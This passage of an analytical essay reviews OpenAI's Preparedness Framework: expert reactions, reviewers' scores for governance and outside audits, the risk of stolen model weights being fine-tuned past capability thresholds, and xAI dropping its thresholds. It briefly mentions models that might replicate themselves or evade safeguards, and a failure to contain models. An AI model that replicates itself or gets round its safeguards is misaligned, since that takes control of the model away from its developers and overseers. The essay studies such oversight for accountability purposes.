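Goldman and Kahn found experts divided when the 2025 version came out. Several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily, for its clearer risk categories, and for paying more attention to models that might replicate themselves or evade safeguards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it useful that companies were sharing their thinking, but she worried about companies dropping risks just as models came close to posing them. AI Lab Watch considered the new structure more sensible than the old one. Mowshowitz, one of the harshest critics, appreciated how openly OpenAI had explained its plans.

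Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI some of their highest scores for governance, including 90% for the SAG as an advisory committee and 90% for board oversight. This may help security indirectly, since someone inside the company has to read the reports and can object to weak controls. But little of the praise was for the security requirements themselves. The main exception was OpenAI's promise of regular outside assessments and audits, which scored 50%, and no company scored higher.

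In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update to the framework but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. The framework suggests such tests only for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. This limit also matters for theft, because someone who steals the weights has the same access as the public would have after a release.

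A model might fall just short of High capability in biology when OpenAI tests it without refusals. A thief might then push it over the threshold by training it on specialised laboratory data. Because OpenAI would have rated the model below High, Appendix C.3 might never have applied to the stolen weights. Stelling and colleagues judged this part of the framework more favourably, giving OpenAI 90% for matching its tests to the efforts of real attackers. OpenAI also reduces the problem by habitually rating models High as a precaution. But Adler's criticism still applies, because the framework doesn't require the test that would best show what a thief could do.

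### How well the replies hold up

OpenAI's defenders can respond to the criticism that the requirements are vague by arguing that secrecy protects the weights, that detailed rules go out of date, and that auditors can check what the public can't see.

Google DeepMind, G42 and Amazon have each published some of what reviewers found missing from OpenAI's framework, so secrecy is a poor explanation for the gaps. Amazon, however, also sells cloud computing, which gives it commercial reasons to advertise its security.

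The argument that rules go out of date is stronger. Stelling and colleagues distinguish two purposes for a framework. It can help a company learn how to manage new risks, which makes flexible wording reasonable, or it can let outsiders hold the company to account, which requires something definite to check. They conclude that current frameworks suit the first purpose better. OpenAI can't easily claim to want only the first, because it states in its Preparedness Framework that implementing the framework well "requires internal and external accountability".

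Companies can also drop specific commitments when they become inconvenient. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds in July, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. Specific promises are still useful because people can notice when they are removed, as they did with xAI's numbers. OpenAI, by contrast, could hold its "regular" reviews less often without changing the text of its framework.

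OpenAI deserves credit for requiring outside security audits, which are the best answer to the worry about secrecy. Stelling and colleagues still gave it only 25% for outside verification, because the framework requires auditors to validate the controls already in place but not to assess whether those controls are enough to stop the likely thieves. It also mentions no audits for Critical models.

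In its scores, SaferAI gives companies credit for committing to audits whether or not they keep the commitment. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI ignored its 2023 promise to have independent auditors check its risk evaluations.

### Promises and practice

Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores can mislead. A company would score well if it wrote down impressive measures and ignored them, while a short, cautious framework would earn a bad score even if the company's security was excellent. Independent audits are the main way to distinguish such companies. The Hugging Face incident is direct evidence of a failure at OpenAI, though mainly a failure to contain its models.

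The missing Critical standard is the clearest example of how reviewers' complaints about the text can still have practical consequences. In 2025 Mowshowitz knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate at that level and asked OpenAI to say so if it agreed. The SaferAI study criticised the same gap, along with the rule that lets OpenAI end a halt without showing that its safeguards work. Secrecy and flexibility are weak defences here, because OpenAI had planned to fill the gap in time and still hadn't published a standard when Astra made the question urgent.
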